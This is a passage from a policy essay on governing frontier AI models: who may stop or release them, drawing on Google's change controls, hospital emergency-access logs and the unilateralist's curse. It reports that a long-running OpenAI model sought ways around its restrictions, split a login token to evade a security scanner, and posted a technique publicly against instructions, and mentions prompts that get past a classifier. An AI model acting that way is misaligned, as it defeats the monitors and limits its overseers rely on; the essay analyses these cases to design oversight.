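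Chan also complains that if a company publishes tests of the finished product while its staff use a version with fewer protections, the published results describe a model that nobody inside the company is using. An evaluator would have to test both versions, each in the conditions in which people use it.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators, in a confidential annex, how many people hold each level of access to internal models. They also propose that companies report again within 14 days if something undermines the case for a model's safety. That would improve oversight, but 14 days is too long to wait when containing an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

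OpenAI dealt faster with an earlier problem, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model that could work alone for very long periods kept looking for ways around its restrictions. It once split a login token into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI suspended staff access, built tests from the failures it had seen, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only actions the company considered minor.

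The monitor can pause a session, but the employee using the model may restart it if she thinks the alarm was false. That is sensible for a small mistake, because she knows what she asked for. But she is also waiting for the answer, so someone else should decide whether to restart the session after a serious alarm.

### Google's rules for changing live systems

Large software companies faced a similar problem long before they had frontier models. An engineer who can change a live email service could read millions of people's messages or take the service down with a typing error. Google has published unusually detailed accounts of how it limits both risks.

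Most of Google's services run on Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, a Google paper, describes the main check on what Borg runs. When an engineer writes a change, a second engineer has to review and approve it before it enters the shared code. An automated system then builds the program from that code and records how. When someone asks Borg to run the program, another check compares this record with the service's rules. It can refuse to start the program if the rules require reviewed code and the record doesn't show that the code was reviewed. This prevents the engineer from getting around her reviewer by building a different version on her own laptop.

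Staff change live systems through tools that test commands before running them, and some sensitive actions need a second person's approval. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Heather Adkins, Betsy Beyer and colleagues estimate that these controls could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages that Google examined. The controls therefore make up for some of the time they take, even if no employee ever acts maliciously.

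An AI developer could treat a release the same way. The evaluator would sign a record identifying the exact version of the model she tested and the safeguards it had. A different person would sign the decision to release it. The system that serves the public would block any model that lacked either signature or whose fingerprint didn't match the test record. This would catch the common error of testing one snapshot and shipping a slightly later one, but it wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

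A service can fail when the usual reviewer is unavailable, so Google has a "breakglass" procedure that lets an engineer bypass the normal controls. Adkins and colleagues advise restricting it to the team responsible for the service, testing it regularly and monitoring every use closely. Without a log that someone has time to read, the procedure would simply be a gap in the controls.

### When emergency access becomes routine

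In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006) examined a month of access logs from hospitals in central Norway. Staff could normally open only the patient records that their role and department allowed. If they needed another record, they could grant themselves access by giving a reason. The system logged this, but nobody could have read the log.

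| In one month | Total | Share involving the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose records staff opened | 99,352 | 54% |
| Staff with access to the system | 12,258 | 43% |

These exceptions added more than 295,000 entries to the log that month, or about 56 for each person who used them. At two minutes per entry, checking them all would take about 60 full-time auditors. Many of the reasons staff typed were uninformative or even false, so the auditors would have learned little from them. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the mechanism far too often for its use to be considered exceptional.

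Most of those staff were probably trying to treat patients. Hospital work routinely crosses departments, but the ordinary permissions didn't allow for that. Refusing the requests could have hurt people, so the better remedy was to find common patterns in the log and add them to the normal rules. Real exceptions would then be rare enough to investigate.

AI companies could slip into the same habit. Suppose a manager is allowed to waive a required test for an urgent launch by writing a short justification. The board can ask her about one waiver a year, but if half of all launches have one, waivers have become the normal release process and the company no longer follows its written rule. A company could set a limit in advance, such as two waivers a year, and treat a third waiver as proof that either the test takes too long or managers are ignoring it.

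### The case for a stop button

The main reason to let evaluators halt a model but not release one is that mistaken halts are easier to reverse. If an evaluator wrongly pauses a test for a day, the company loses only that day, but it cannot take back weights that someone has wrongly released. Even a model that stays on the company's servers can do things in an afternoon that nobody can undo. OpenAI's long-running model once posted a technique on a public website against instructions. Staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cited it.

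A rough calculation shows how early an evaluator should stop. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm if the run continues and *C* the cost of a pause. Assuming that a pause prevents the harm, she should stop when

*pH* > *C*

Suppose a pause costs $200,000 and an escape would cost $50 million. An evaluator should then pause whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.4%. If she pauses each time the chance is 1%, 99 out of 100 pauses will be false alarms, but each will still be the right decision. A company that judges evaluators by how often their alarms prove correct will teach them to wait too long. Authority to stop was unclear at OpenAI in July 2026, so its on-call staff faced this kind of choice with no firm rule to protect them.

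An evaluator can do her work without the power to release a model. A release also depends on matters she may not have studied, including security, the law and how well the safeguards work at scale. If she could release a model based on her own test, nobody else would have to review the test.

Speed is less of an obstacle to shutdown than it was. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. With such a system, most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to stop the model.

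### The case against, and some limits

A stop can last longer than a day and do harm beyond the lost time. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Delaying a model that finds security flaws also leaves those flaws unfixed for longer. Withdrawing a model that people already use can interrupt work at a hospital or company, so halting a public service needs stronger evidence than halting a test.

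The risk of a wrongful stop also grows with the number of people who can order one. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg show that when several people can each act alone, the most mistaken of them tends to decide for everyone. If each of 20 evaluators has an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, the chance that at least one does so is 33%. The same calculation applies if 20 people can each release a dangerous model, and the case for never letting one person act alone is much stronger there.

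A time limit solves much of this problem. One evaluator could stop a launch for 48 hours, but a longer delay would need the agreement of a second evaluator who had looked at the evidence. With the same figures, a third of safe launches would be delayed by two days, but only about 6% would be delayed longer. The rule has to forbid a new stop based on the same evidence, or 20 evaluators taking turns could hold up a launch for 40 days.

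Somebody could also stop a model in bad faith. A competitor might bribe an evaluator to delay a launch, or an intruder might use her account to halt both the models and the programs that monitor them. OpenAI's Control Room stops research models if Control Room goes down, which is the safer way to fail, but an attacker who can crash it can then stop research. A stop button should therefore have its own log and login, and leave monitors running.

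Managers can also make the stop button useless by restarting the model. Someone has to be able to reverse a mistaken stop, and at all three companies that person will usually be senior to the evaluator and more eager to launch. A company could at least discourage managers from overruling the evaluator by requiring whoever restarts the model to sign a written response to her evidence. The board committee would receive both the evidence and the response before the restart, because afterwards it could do little more than comment.

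If evaluators have the power to stop a model, managers may assume that the model is safe because nobody has used that power, much as two approvers become less careful when each relies on the other. The evaluators might only have run out of time. A release should still require them to state what they tested and what they found.

Safeguards can follow the same pattern, since tightening one resembles a stop and loosening one resembles a release. An evaluator who finds a prompt that gets past the biological classifier could immediately switch on a stricter setting for a limited time, but returning to the old setting would need someone else's approval. The stricter setting will annoy some legitimate users and may do real damage to a security team responding to an attack, so the company also needs someone on call who can restore access for a named customer within minutes.
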